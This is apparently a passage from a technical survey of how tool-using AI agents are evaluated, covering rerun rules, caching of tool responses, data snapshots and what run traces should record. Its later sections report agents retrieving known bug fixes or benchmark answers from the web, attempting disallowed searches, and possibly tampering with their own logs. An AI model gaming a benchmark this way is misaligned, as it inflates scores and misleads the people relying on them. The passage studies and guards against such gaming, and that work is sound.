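In *HippoCamp*, Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 581 questions about the contents of personal computers. ChatGPT Agent Mode, a commercial product, often gave incomplete outputs or left out file references, so the researchers had to rerun it. The reruns gave them outputs to grade, but a single question often took 10 to 15 minutes, and they note that rerunning increased the variation between runs.

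The approach can also inflate the score, because the agent may have left out a reference by mistake. ChatGPT Agent Mode answered 62.8 per cent of factual questions correctly, compared with 48.2 per cent for the next best system, a GPT-5.2 agent working in a terminal. Even if reruns had raised ChatGPT Agent Mode's score by a fifth, as in the example above, it would have scored about 52 per cent without them and still come first.

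*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has a stricter rule, which counts every attempt once the agent can act. Its agents repair servers and storage systems, with three scored attempts at each of 12 tasks. If the environment or the agent fails to start, the researchers try again without recording a score, so setup problems don't count against the agent. If a scored attempt times out or crashes, the grader checks whatever state remains, and the attempt scores zero if the environment is too damaged to check.

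This rule exists because an agent with full control of a machine can disconnect it from the network, and a more lenient rule would give the agent another try for doing so. The drawback is that a provider outage halfway through an attempt also counts against the agent, which corresponds to the 47.5 per cent in the table. Configurations that use less reliable providers will lose more.

Rerunning every failure could change a ranking. In Gao and colleagues' results, Gemini 3.5 Flash had a perfect result in 63.9 per cent of attempts and Kimi K2.7 Code in 55.6 per cent. But Kimi solved 75.0 per cent of the tasks perfectly at least once in three attempts, compared with 66.7 per cent for Gemini, so an evaluator who kept the best of the three would rank Kimi higher.

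*ThunderSync* (Kang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which compares methods of training agents, allows an attempt to be replaced during a run only when an infrastructure fault invalidated it. The replacement uses the same task, model checkpoint and random seed, and every retry stays on record. Mistakes, refusals and exhausted budgets still count as failures. If a task stays unavailable, the evaluation counts as incomplete, because dropping the task could raise the score.

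This rule protects agents from mid-run outages, and reusing the seed prevents the evaluator from choosing a luckier one. However, someone has to determine the cause of each failure, which is hard when a container crashes during a large installation that the agent started. The rule also does not remove the selection effect from the table, because replacing only infrastructure failures still replaces more long runs than short ones. One broken task can also delay the result for the whole benchmark.

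*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* uses an all-or-nothing policy because of this selection effect. If any of the 25 games in a block has a technical failure that the software cannot recover from, the policy is to discard the whole block, including finished games, and restart it. This happened once, after the host computer rebooted. The policy suits a reboot because a reboot stops many runs at once and is unlikely to recur.

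However, the policy takes a lot of agent time. Games took an average of 6 hours and 8 minutes, so 25 of them used about 150 hours of agent time, although many ran in parallel. The time needed also rises quickly with the size of the block. If 1 per cent of runs fail irrecoverably, a block of 25 has a 78 per cent chance of finishing, but a block of 89, the size of Terminal-Bench, has only 41 per cent.

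The study kept such failures rare by resuming interrupted runs. A supervising program restarted the agent if it crashed or showed no activity for 30 minutes, up to ten times per game. Each restart kept the game and the agent's files but started a new conversation, so the agent had to work out the situation from its files. Resuming keeps difficult runs in the results, though losing the conversation may change the agent's performance.

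Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, used the same policy for a larger set of tests, with a supervisor that normally resumed the saved conversation. Restarts were intended for crashes, but they also gave agents that had stopped acting more chances to continue. The control program exited after two returns in a row without an action, and the supervisor treated this like any other exit.

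Rodionov discarded and reran five sets of tasks for technical reasons. In three, some containers did not start in time. In another, the model service ran out of capacity before the first action of a game. The fifth was interrupted by accident. In the first four cases, the affected agents had not yet acted, so their performance could not have caused the failure. Gao and colleagues' rule would have meant repeating only the affected tasks in those four sets, with far fewer reruns and little risk of bias.

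Discarding whole blocks can also leave an evaluator with less data. Rodionov found that agents had tried to search the web in 15 of 8,424 task runs, although the evaluation's rules did not allow it. He dropped all five blocks that contained such an attempt, 415 runs in total, and could not afford to repeat them. Five experimental conditions therefore have two blocks of results instead of three.

An evaluator who cannot resume interrupted runs or run a new block can report a range from the original runs. The lower end counts every interrupted run as a failure, and the upper end counts every one as a success. In the example with a true score of 50 per cent, the expected range is 47.5 to 60 per cent. This range includes the true score whatever caused the interruptions, and it narrows as interruptions become rarer.

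## What does caching tool responses hold fixed?

Rerunning a task from a clean state repeats the test only if the tools return what they returned before. In the flight task, the evaluator owns the database and can restore it. A live travel website may change its prices overnight, alter its request format or close down. An evaluator who can't copy the data behind a tool can still cache the tool's responses.

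### Scores that nobody could repeat

ToolBench, a benchmark from 2023, let agents call thousands of public web services through the RapidAPI marketplace. Months after its release, *StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reran four ToolBench agents on one group of 200 tasks with the original settings, and all four scored lower. ToolLLaMA, an open model trained to use these services, fell from 57.0 to 34.0 per cent when it could backtrack and try other calls, and from 25.0 to 15.0 per cent when it could not. GPT-3.5 with backtracking fell only from 54.5 to 53.2 per cent.

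The researchers then sent 16,464 test calls to the services, and 44.4 per cent succeeded. About 26 per cent of all the calls failed because of errors in the locally stored documentation, which the researchers later fixed, and the remaining 30 per cent failed for other reasons, such as lost connections, changed parameters and missing authorisation. *LiveMCPBench* (Mo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites the full 55.6 per cent as services that are no longer available, which overstates the losses.

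The grader also added some instability. ToolBench used GPT-3.5 to judge whether a task was solvable, and counted any task judged unsolvable as a pass. Three runs of GPT-3.5 with backtracking scored between 46.5 and 55.0 per cent, so the grader could account for small changes but probably not for ToolLLaMA's 23-point drop. Guo and colleagues replaced the grader with GPT-4 and kept only the 765 of 1,100 tasks that a panel of three models judged solvable.

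### From a cache to a trained simulator

StableToolBench puts a virtual server between the agent and the services. The server stores each response under a cache key that combines the service's category, the tool, the name of the interface and the arguments. When a call arrives, the server looks for the call's key in the cache. If the key isn't there, the server calls the real service. If that fails, GPT-4 Turbo simulates a response using the service's documentation and up to five real calls from the cache. The server then saves the new response, whether it came from the service or the simulator.

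To test this design, the researchers disabled up to half of the working tools. Scores fell considerably when agents received only an error, but hardly changed with the virtual server. GPT-4 Turbo with backtracking scored 73.2 per cent with every tool working and 74.2 per cent with half of them disabled.

The score can stay this stable even if the simulated responses are wrong. The researchers say that a simulated weather service only has to give a reasonable temperature, not the real one. They also prompted the simulator to leave the error field empty and provide useful content, so an agent would rarely see a simulated tool fail. When three people compared 70 simulated responses with real ones, they could not reliably tell which were real. This comparison tested whether the responses were plausible, not whether they were correct, and a response that states a false fare rule can still be plausible.

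In *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) replaced the prompted simulator with MirrorAPI, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters that they fine-tuned on 95,272 pairs of requests and responses from more than 7,000 interfaces. They measured how closely it copied real responses using BLEU, which scores overlap in wording from 0 to 100. On interfaces from its training data, MirrorAPI scored between 74 and 86, while GPT-4o scored between 10 and 15. On successful calls to unfamiliar interfaces, MirrorAPI's score fell to 35.6, still above GPT-4o's 13.4.

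The researchers also ran agents on 158 new tasks with the real services, with GPT-4o simulating them, and with MirrorAPI. The agents' scores with MirrorAPI were close to those with the real services, while their scores with GPT-4o were much lower. However, the researchers had removed every task that involved an unavailable service, so the comparison covers only working services.

MirrorAPI does not reproduce connection failures, which may remove the advantage of agents that recover well from them. In the 2024 version of StableToolBench, ToolLLaMA scored 46.6 per cent with backtracking and 33.9 per cent without it. When a version of MirrorAPI tuned on the benchmark's cache simulated the tools, ToolLLaMA scored 22.9 per cent with backtracking and 22.8 per cent without it. The researchers suggest that backtracking helps less when fewer tools fail. They had also changed the grader to GPT-4o,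 so the simulator may not explain the whole difference. A StableToolBench score means little unless the simulator version and the grader are reported with it.

### A deterministic cache

A cache makes tool responses repeatable only if the harness treats every call by the same rules. One set of rules looks like this:

```
call(tool, arguments):
    if tool changes data:
        result = execute(tool, arguments)
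        log(tool, arguments, "executed", result)
        return result

    key = hash(tool name, tool version,
               normalize(arguments), environment state)

    if key in cache:
        log(key, "hit")
        return cache[key]

    result, source = miss_rule(tool, arguments)   # fixed before the first run
    log(key, "miss", source, result)              # cache stays unchanged
    return result
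```

To normalise the arguments, the harness puts their names in a fixed order, fills in default values and converts dates to one format, so that equivalent requests are written the same way. It must not merge requests that the tool treats differently. For example, it can ignore case in an airport code, but case may matter in a file name. The tool version prevents the harness from returning a response in an outdated format, and the environment state identifies the current contents of the database.

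A cache hit fixes q in the formula for the probability of a run, because only one observation can follow the call. It does not change p, so the model may choose different calls in the next run, and some of these may not be in the cache. If each call hits with probability h, independently of the others, all n calls in a run hit with probability hⁿ. For a run of ten calls, this is 74 per cent when h is 0.97 but only 6 per cent when h is 0.76. Real misses are not independent, but a cache that covers most calls can still leave most long runs with at least one miss.

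The cache should also stay frozen while the evaluator is scoring agents. If the harness keeps adding responses, the first agent to make a call may get a live response while later agents get a saved copy, so the order of the runs could affect the scores.

### Choosing a rule for misses

Suppose the flight agent searches for morning flights only, and the cache holds no response for that search. The harness can return an error, call the live tool or simulate a response:

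| Rule on a miss | Can others repeat the result? | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Return an error | Yes | A sensible call fails because nobody made it before |
| Call the live tool | Only while the service and its data stay the same | The score depends on the date of the run |
| Simulate a response | Mostly, if the simulator and its settings stay the same | The agent acts on invented facts |

After an error, the agent can search again without the time filter, using one more call. The error message should identify the response as unavailable in this test, because an agent that reads "no results" may conclude that there are no morning flights. The live tool may return a new flight that is missing from the answer key. A simulator may return a made-up refundable flight for $149, which the agent then tries to book.

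In *Firefly* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the environment for training and testing agents simulates some tool responses and returns errors for others. The harness returns a saved response if the call's arguments exactly match those of a saved call. Otherwise, a language model compares the call with the most similar saved ones. It returns a saved response if the call means the same thing as a saved one, writes a new response if they differ in a minor detail, and rejects the call with an error if they differ in meaning.

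Of 124,765 calls by a 4-billion-parameter model and 15 further-trained versions of it, 33.1 per cent were exact matches, 18.4 per cent received saved responses to equivalent calls, 13.8 per cent received new responses and 34.7 per cent resulted in errors. An exact-match cache with no other rule would therefore have rejected two-thirds of the calls.

Lu and colleagues argue that most of the errors were responses to wrong calls. In failed runs, 66.8 per cent of calls differed in a major way from the saved ones, compared with 13.8 per cent in successful runs. But the same pattern would appear if some of these calls were valid and the errors caused the runs to fail. Sending a sample of the rejected calls to the live tools would help separate the two explanations.

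*GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a response whenever a call is not in the cache. An agent plans trips for groups of simulated travellers, using ten tools for maps, transport, weather and web search. Each tool has its own cache, keyed by the normalised arguments, and the benchmark has 253,533 saved responses in all. On a miss, the harness gives DeepSeek-V4-Flash the eight saved calls with the most similar arguments as examples for writing a response.

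The harness stores simulated responses in a separate log, so the main cache contains only real ones. If the two were mixed without labels, nobody could later tell a real train timetable from an invented one, and the simulator might use an invented timetable as an example when generating another. Researchers can also use the log to send the missed calls to the real services later and build a better cache.

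If another run makes the same uncached call, the simulator has to write a new response, which can vary slightly even at a temperature of zero. Saving simulated responses in a second, labelled cache would make them repeatable without mixing them with the real ones.

To see whether simulation changed the scores, Cheng and colleagues also ran four models with live tools behind the cache. The scores here are averages of four measures on a 100-point scale:

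| Model | Calls per task | Hit rate | Score with simulation | Score with live tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 12.3 | 37.7% | 41.33 | 40.78 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33.8 | 66.8% | 54.62 | 54.45 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 20.3 | 62.6% | 26.88 | 27.11 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 20.0 | 61.7% | 36.84 | 37.26 |

The scores differ by less than 0.6 points, which is good evidence that simulation did not shift these averages much, but weaker evidence that the simulated responses were accurate. The live mode also checked the cache first, so about 37 to 67 per cent of its responses were cached. And one of the four measures, the share of travellers' preferences that the agent discovered, depends more on the agent's questions to the travellers than on its tools.

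### Where a cache misleads

A cache can return a response that was correct when the harness saved it but is wrong by the time the agent sees it. *TVCACHE* (Kumar, Kataria and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a file, edits it and reads it again. If the cache key contains only the tool and its arguments, the second read returns the old text, and the agent may conclude that its edit failed. The same thing happens in the flight task if the agent buys the last seat on F2 and then searches again.

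They built their cache for training, and its key includes the whole sequence of earlier calls. The agent gets a saved response only if it made the same earlier calls, though the harness can skip calls that it knows only read data. This is safe as long as the tools are deterministic, but two different sequences that lead to the same state do not share a response. Shortening the sequence is risky. The simulator in *PhGPO* (2026) stores its outputs under a key with a truncated history, so two runs that differ only in the missing part could receive the same response.

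Calls that change data cause a worse problem. If the harness answers `book_flight` from the cache, the agent receives a confirmation number, but the database contains no reservation and the grader fails the run. *ToolCaching* (2026) warns that caching such commands indiscriminately can cause incorrect or unsafe behavior. *From Relevance to Validity* (2026), which tests agents with the cache-tuned version of MirrorAPI, avoids the problem by allowing only requests that read data. It also states that its experiment evaluates virtual services, not live ones.

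Caching an error can make a brief fault permanent. If `get_fare_rules` timed out on the day the evaluator filled the cache, every later agent gets the same timeout, even if it retries. In StableToolBench, Guo and colleagues filtered out most errors by keyword but kept some for realism. A better rule is to save an error only if the call's arguments caused it, for example by including an impossible date. The training data for MirrorAPI follow a similar principle and include about 10,000 calls that failed because of their parameters.

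Even a response without an error goes out of date. If the cache lists F2 at $164 and the real price has risen to $210, the test still works as long as the answer key uses the old price. The test breaks when the cache mixes responses from different days, because a search from March and fare rules from May may contradict each other. Lu and colleagues reduce this risk for tools such as weather forecasts by ranking the saved calls from each task's reference solution first, so the agent is more likely to see the data used for the answer key.

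Two requests can also mean the same thing but have different cache keys. Cheng and colleagues found that misses came from small differences in place names, search radii and the precision of coordinates. Rounding coordinates to three decimal places would turn some of these misses into hits, but it could also give two restaurants on the same street the same key.

A cache favours agents whose requests resemble those that filled it, which affects comparisons between agents. With StableToolBench's final cache, the four agents whose earlier calls were in the initial cache had hit rates of 96.5 to 97.0 per cent. For newer GPT models, the rates were 88 to 91 per cent without backtracking and 76 to 78 per cent with it. In GroupTravelBench, about 62 per cent of GPT-5.1's calls went to the simulator, compared with 33 per cent of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, so the two models received noticeably different mixes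 of cached and simulated responses from the same software.

The size of a cache is a poor guide to its coverage. An earlier version of StableToolBench's cache held 91.6 per cent of the final entries but gave hit rates of only about 35 per cent. The last entries probably raised the hit rates so much because they came from runs of the same or similar agents on the same tasks. *MTA-Agent* (2026) fills its cache from the agent's own earlier runs, which makes sense for training that agent but would favour it in a comparison. For an evaluation, every configuration should contribute pilot runs to the cache before the evaluator freezes it, and the results should include each configuration's hit rate.

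### Call budgets and faster responses

A cache hit should count against the call budget just as a live call does, so that an agent's allowance does not depend on what the cache holds.

Under a time limit, caching can favour the agent with the higher hit rate. Suppose two agents each take 30 turns, and each turn has 10 seconds of generation and one tool call, which takes 20 seconds on a cache miss and almost no time on a hit. An agent with a hit rate of 97 per cent would finish in about 318 seconds and one with a hit rate of 38 per cent in about 672 seconds, so a 600-second timeout would cut off only the second agent.

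Using a cache and containers prepared in advance, Kumar and colleagues cut one model's median tool-call time from 18.68 to 2.70 seconds in training runs on medium-difficulty terminal tasks. To keep time limits comparable, the harness can record how long each call originally took and add that time to the run's clock on every cache hit, without waiting. When a simulator answers a cache miss, the harness can add the tool's typical time, since the simulator's speed has nothing to do with the agent.

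### Freezing the data instead

A response cache covers only calls that somebody has already made. A snapshot copies the tool's underlying data at a single moment, so the tool can also respond to new calls. With a snapshot of the flight database, a search for morning flights works even if no agent has tried it before, and a booking changes the results of the next search. Prices and fare rules also agree because they were copied at the same moment.

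The evaluator must be able to copy the data and run the tool locally, which is rarely possible with a commercial search engine. A snapshot of selected web pages is feasible, but it replaces the whole web with a small collection, and the evaluator's choice of pages affects how hard the task is.

In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared live and frozen data on two sets of web-research tasks: BFCL Web Search, from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, and MultiAgentBench Research. They used the common harness they had built for seven benchmarks. To make the frozen snapshots, they downloaded the benchmarks' official reference sources and checked the content by hand.

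| Tasks | Model | Score, live | Score, snapshot | Input tokens, live | Input tokens, snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL Web Search | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 24.5% | 59.0% | 126,900 | 16,900 |
| BFCL Web Search | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.0% | 78.5% | 66,200 | 36,800 |
| MultiAgentBench Research | Llama 3.1 70B | 26.3% | 33.3% | 141,500 | 51,700 |
| MultiAgentBench Research | GPT-4o mini | 30.6% | 68.3% | 181,300 | 184,400 |

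All four scores were higher with the snapshot, by 7.0 to 37.7 points. The order of the models stayed the same on both sets of tasks, but the gaps between them changed. Gemini 2.5 Flash's lead over Qwen3-30B-A3B shrank from 46.5 to 19.5 points, while GPT-4o mini's lead over Llama 3.1 70B grew from 4.3 to 35.0.

Zhu and colleagues found several problems in the traces of the live runs. Some reference pages had disappeared, some websites blocked automated visitors and returned empty or garbled text, and some pages had so many advertisements and menus that they used up the token budget. The last problem is consistent with the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which read less than a seventh as much text with the snapshot as in the live runs. It does not explain GPT-4o mini's gain, because that model read slightly more with the snapshot.

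They caution against attributing the gaps to an unstable web, because the snapshots also changed which pages an agent could reach and how the text appeared. A collection built from reference sources leaves out most of the irrelevant and misleading pages that a live search returns, so finding the right evidence is easier. To isolate the effect of instability, an evaluator could freeze all the results of live searches, including the bad pages, and compare runs on those frozen results with new live runs.

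### Repeatability or realism?

Blocked pages and broken services are part of web research, so finding another source when a page fails is a useful skill. A snapshot without such failures doesn't test that skill. On the live web, however, a page may work when one model requests it and be down when another does, so their scores can differ for reasons unrelated to the models.

*LiveMCPBench* holds less fixed: Mo and colleagues packaged 70 tool servers in a container so that every evaluator runs the same software, but many of the tools still fetch current news, prices or weather. A fixed answer key can't cover such tasks, so a language model judges each run against a list of requirements. The best judge agreed with human annotators in about 80 per cent of cases, so this method replaces some uncertainty about the data with uncertainty about the grading.

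For comparing models on the same information, a snapshot is usually the best choice, and a frozen response cache is a reasonable substitute when nobody can copy the data. A company that wants to know how an agent will perform on the live web should test it there, running the competing models on each task at nearly the same time so that they get similar data. An evaluator who relies on a cache or snapshot can run a sample of tasks live, broken pages included, to check whether the ranking holds. The sample should include tasks with many misses, because the frozen tools are most likely to differ from the real ones on those tasks.

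## What should the trace of a run record?

The trace should record which responses came from the cache, so that evaluators can compare cached runs with live ones, and when each call started and ended, so that they can tell slow tools from slow models. The harness must save this information during the run because it can't be recovered later. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), which describes a research assistant with a tamper-evident log, cites a survey that found no shared scheme for recording agent runs.

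A full trace has a header that records the settings for the whole run and a sequence of events that records what happened during it. *An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents* (Zhong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) implemented this structure for web browsing, software repair and short browser tasks.

### The run header

| Part of the setup | What the header records |
|---|---|
| Model | Provider, model name and exact version, sampling settings, reasoning effort |
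| Input | Prompt, tool definitions, and the template that combines them into the model's input |
| Output | Version of the parser, and any constraints on what the model can write |
| Limits | Every limit on calls, tokens, time and memory, with its counting rule and what happens when a run reaches it |
| Failures | Retry caps, waiting times and the rule for reruns |
| Cache | Version of the cache and the rule for misses |
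| Environment | Identifiers of the container image and the data snapshot |
| Code | Hashes of the harness and the grader |

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. It is safer than a version label, because someone can attach the same label to different code later.

The header should record the settings the run actually used, which may differ from those in the evaluator's settings file. Wang and Sang (2026) report such a mismatch in their own data in *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, a study of how software loses tool calls. Seven result files listed the completion cap as 2,048 tokens, but a default value elsewhere in the code had set it to 1,024. When Wang and Sang reran the three main configurations with the higher cap, the number of solved tasks changed by at most one in 100.

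Settings can also change during a run. In an experiment described in *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer* (2026), Ollama, a program for running models locally, converted two models to new files when it first loaded them. The old files produced the first responses and the new files the rest. The harness had recorded the files' fingerprints only at the start, so the original report listed only the old files' fingerprints.

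A hosted model can also change while its name stays the same. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) reports that Together AI switched its DeepSeek R1 service to a newer version of the model without renaming it. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to several providers, could serve the same model at different numerical precisions from one call to the next. The harness should therefore save the model name returned with every response, as *SaltBench* (2026) does. This catches some substitutions, but not those where the provider keeps the old name, so the trace should also record the date of each request and the provider that handled it.

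### The events

Each event includes the raw model output, the parsed call, the attempt number, the cache status, the response, any error, the start and end times, the tokens used and the budget left. Some of these fields apply only to model responses and others only to tool calls.

Suppose the flight agent has a limit of six calls, and its first search times out after ten seconds. The harness may resend a failed search once, and resends do not count against the limit. The record could look like this:

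```
1  MODEL RESPONSE    0.0–3.1 s
   raw output:   search_flights(from="BOS", to="DEN", date="14 May")
   stop reason:  end of response
   tokens:       640 in, 58 out
   parsed:       call A = search_flights {BOS, DEN, 14 May}

2  TOOL ATTEMPT      3.1–13.1 s
   call A, attempt 1     cache: miss
   response:     none
   error:        tool timeout after 10 s
   calls left:   5

3  WAIT              13.1–13.8 s
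   reason:       backoff before resending call A

4  TOOL ATTEMPT      13.8–15.0 s
   call A, attempt 2     cache: miss
   response:     F1 $129, F2 $164, F3 $188
   error:        none
   calls left:   5
   sent to model: full response

...

15 END OF RUN        48.6 s
   reason:       agent finished
   calls used:   4 of 6
```

Both attempts carry the label "call A", so a reader can tell that the harness, not the model, repeated the search. The times show that the failed attempt and the wait took 10.7 seconds, none of which the model spent generating text. An evaluator can also use these fields to recount the calls under another study's counting rule.

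The line "sent to model" is necessary because many harnesses shorten long responses. If the tool returned forty flights and the harness passed on only the first ten, the agent may have missed the right one because the harness had cut it.

The last event gives the reason for stopping. If several conditions applied, it should list them all, since a label that mentions only a limit can hide the fact that the run also reached a wrong conclusion, as in *ToolBottleneckBench*. If the last event is missing, the run or the logging probably crashed. Zhong and colleagues automatically exclude from their published figures any run that lacks this event or other required information. Their check admitted 930 records and excluded 1,184, but the excluded records include preliminary tests and diagnostics, so the share excluded is not a failure rate. Excluded runs should still appear in the count of attempts,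 because dropping them without notice can raise a score, as selective reruns can.

The recorder should run outside the agent's control, since an agent with shell access may be able to change or delete its own log. *K-Dense BYOK* uses a separate recorder for this reason. When a step exceeds one of the recorder's limits, the recorder marks that step so that readers know something may be missing from its record.

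### Raw output and parsed calls

If a parser does not recognise the format of a tool call, it may return an empty list without raising an error. The harness then receives the same result as when the model makes no tool call.

Wang and Sang measured how much this can matter by testing Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open programming model, on vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. vLLM's documentation recommends the Hermes parser for the Qwen2.5 family, but the Coder models usually write their tool calls in a different format. Wang and Sang replaced the serving adapter (the input template and the parser) with one made for the Coder models, and kept the model's weights and the other evaluation settings the same.

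| Test | Documented adapter | Dedicated adapter |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL `simple_python`, score | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| BFCL `multi_turn_base`, score | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| *τ-bench* retail, calls executed | 0 | 636 |
| *τ-bench* retail, tasks solved out of 115 | 7 | 10 |

The adapter's template and parser had to match. On 200 BFCL requests, the parser found calls in 196 responses when the researchers replaced both, and in none when they replaced either one alone. The small gain on *τ-bench* could easily be chance, so we can infer little about the adapter's effect on success there from its effect on the number of calls.

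Of the 200 raw responses under the documented adapter, 166 contained a recognisable tool call. The researchers later ran a separate program on the 100 saved responses from `simple_python`. It extracted 97 calls with a valid structure, and the benchmark's official checker accepted 92 of them. An evaluator who had saved the raw text could therefore correct the score from zero to about 92 per cent without running the model again. With only the parsed calls, which were 100 empty lists, they might conclude that the model can't use tools. This correction works only for single-turn tests, because in a longer run the agent's later actions would have depended on tool responses it never received.

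The trace also needs the parsed calls, because the raw text does not show what the harness executed. In one of two training runs that Wang and Sang compared, the parser accepted 16,912 calls but the harness executed 16,844. In 40 responses the model had requested several calls at once, and the harness was set to execute only the first. Someone reading the raw text alone would assume the model had received results for all of them.

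The two training runs differed only in the parser registered in the training software. With the mismatched parser, the model's calls led to 10 tool executions over 150 training steps. With the matching parser, they led to 16,844. But performance did not detectably improve. On 542 programming problems that were not used in training, the model trained with working tools solved 427 and the other solved 430. In a second test, where the model had to call the tool itself, each solved 248. The researchers made only one training run per condition, so they could have missed a modest gain. The final scores were too close to reveal that one model had trained almost entirely without its tool.

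An interface can also change what the model writes, and the raw output alone won't show this, so the header has to list any constraints on the output. For example, Llama-3.1-8B often tried to call the function it was supposed to write instead of the tool for testing its code. A setting called `strict`, which forces the model to write calls in the permitted form, cut these mistaken calls from 22 to zero in 100 problems and raised the number solved from 44 to 61.

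Truncating saved responses can remove evidence of tool calls. Wang and Sang saved at most 4,000 characters per response in these evaluations, and 18 of 100 first responses from their largest Qwen2.5-Coder model reached that limit. The researchers could not tell whether the missing parts contained calls.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Kapoor and colleagues built the largest shared collection of traces described here. They ran agents 21,730 times, using nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web browsing, science and customer service, for about $40,000. The logs contain 2.5 billion tokens of model calls.

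One evaluation harness uses a logging tool called Weave, which automatically captures model calls, tool calls, request settings and token use. It labels them by task so that a reader can reconstruct a run. The harness also saves error messages and the files the agent produced, and calculates the cost. Agent developers barely have to change their code, which makes it practical to collect the same information from very different agents.

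Reading 2.5 billion tokens by hand is impossible, so the researchers used Docent, a tool in which a language model checks each transcript against written criteria. They applied it to 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks to study failures and reliability, and also used it on *τ-bench*. The transcripts revealed several things that the scores did not:

- Some agents took actions that would do serious harm in real use, such as booking a flight with the wrong credit card. Many benchmarks give such a run zero, the same score as an agent that safely declines to answer.
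- In eight runs on AssistantBench, a set of web-research tasks, agents found the benchmark's answers online.
- In about 40 per cent of failed runs, the agent met an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file.
- An agent supplied with *τ-bench* had real test tasks among the examples in its prompt. The researchers had already spent about $1,000 on runs with this agent, and they discarded all of its results.

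On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, 40.3 per cent of failed runs met an obstacle, but so did 10.6 per cent of successful ones, so the environment did not necessarily cause all of those failures. The contrast was much larger on AssistantBench, at 56.4 against 2.3 per cent, but the criterion there counted only runs that ended without a final answer, which were almost certain to fail.

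When people checked samples of Docent's flags for three criteria, they agreed with 87, 94 and 100 per cent of them. The researchers did not measure how many cases Docent missed, so harmful actions and shortcuts may be more common than these results suggest.

### Cursor's audit of coding runs

SWE-bench Pro asks agents to fix bugs in public software projects. The developers have already fixed these bugs, so an agent with internet access may be able to find the answer. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes how Cursor, which sells an AI code editor and trains its own coding model, used traces to look for this behaviour. Cursor had an AI auditor read 731 traces from Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum reasoning effort, without telling the auditor which runs had passed.

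According to Cursor, 63 per cent of the successful runs had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. In 57 per cent of all traces, the agent found the fix on the web, and in 9 per cent it searched the project's saved history for it.

Cursor then removed the history, blocked nearly all internet access and ran the benchmark again. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7 to 54.0. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. The same restrictions changed the ranking on a related benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual. Among the 18 combinations of model and reasoning effort that Cursor lists, Composer 2.5 dropped from ninth to last, and Opus 4.6 at maximum effort rose from fifteenth to eighth.

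The audit and the second experiment measure different things. If 63 per cent of Opus 4.8's successes used a retrieved fix, then the model solved about 55 per cent of all tasks that way, yet its score fell by only 14 points. It could probably have fixed most of those bugs without looking up the answer. Traces can show how an agent reached its result, but finding out whether it could have succeeded another way requires a new run.

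Even the 14 points may not all come from leaked answers, since the restrictions also stopped agents from reading ordinary documentation online. Cursor doesn't report how accurate the auditor was, and notes that the amount of cheating depended on the prompt. It also used software images made before SWE-bench's maintainers removed the future commit history. Cursor competes with some of the companies whose models it tested, but its own model had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro.

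### Proposed minimum packages

Several researchers have proposed a minimum set of records to accompany a result. The idea is older than language-model agents. *Reliable validation of Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2022) suggested adding "minimal traces" to existing methods for making results reproducible.

Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling*, propose a Minimal Reproducible Evaluation Package with five parts:

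1. Exact versions of the environment and the tasks.
2. Logs of the intermediate steps, detailed enough to replay a run and explain its failures.
3. An automatic classification of failures.
4. Statistics that show the spread of results, with confidence intervals.
5. A statement of which properties the evaluation tested.

Their survey is about systems that predict how an environment will respond to an action, so the last part covers properties such as whether predictions stay consistent over many steps. Tools already exist for versions, logs and statistics, but the other two parts need new software. The package includes observations, actions and confirmations from the environment, but leaves out raw model output, limits and retries, which matter for tool use. An evaluator could follow it and still miss the parser failure that Wang and Sang found.

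Wang and Sang's own list covers that gap. It includes the versions of the model, template and parser, the request errors, and separate counts of the calls written by the model, accepted by the parser, sent to the tool, executed and returned. A sudden drop from one count to the next shows where calls are disappearing. They also provide a short script that requests a simple tool call before the evaluation starts, which is an easy way to catch a mismatched parser.

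Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept a fuller record in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*. They had Claude Opus 5 build simple prediction models for 36 tasks from scientific papers and compared the results with the papers' deep-learning models. For each attempt, the harness keeps the transcript, every script the agent ran, its predictions and the scores. A run record gives the container image, the code version, the model and its reasoning effort, and a hash that covers the prompt, the time limit and the harness code. The harness also keeps a network log from a relay outside the container. All the agent's network requests go through this relay, so the log doesn't depend on the agent's own account.

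These records let the researchers check what agents had done as well as what the rules allowed. Across 517 attempts in three experiments, every request went to a permitted address. In eight attempts, the agent requested a file that the researchers had withheld, and each time it was not there. In two of the longest attempts, the agent used published scores from the task documentation to estimate how well its own model would do.

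The researchers kept records of every attempt, including failed ones, so they could report the average result with and without the failures. In the main experiment, 23 of 180 attempts produced no usable predictions. The average result was 85.7 per cent of the published models' improvement over a trivial prediction when the researchers left these attempts out, and 79.6 per cent when they counted them as zero.

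*Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer* describes a run that lacked such a record. Its researchers could not reproduce their own published figure of 57 per cent because they had not saved the individual outputs. The code version listed for the run did not exist when the run began.

### Storage, privacy and publication

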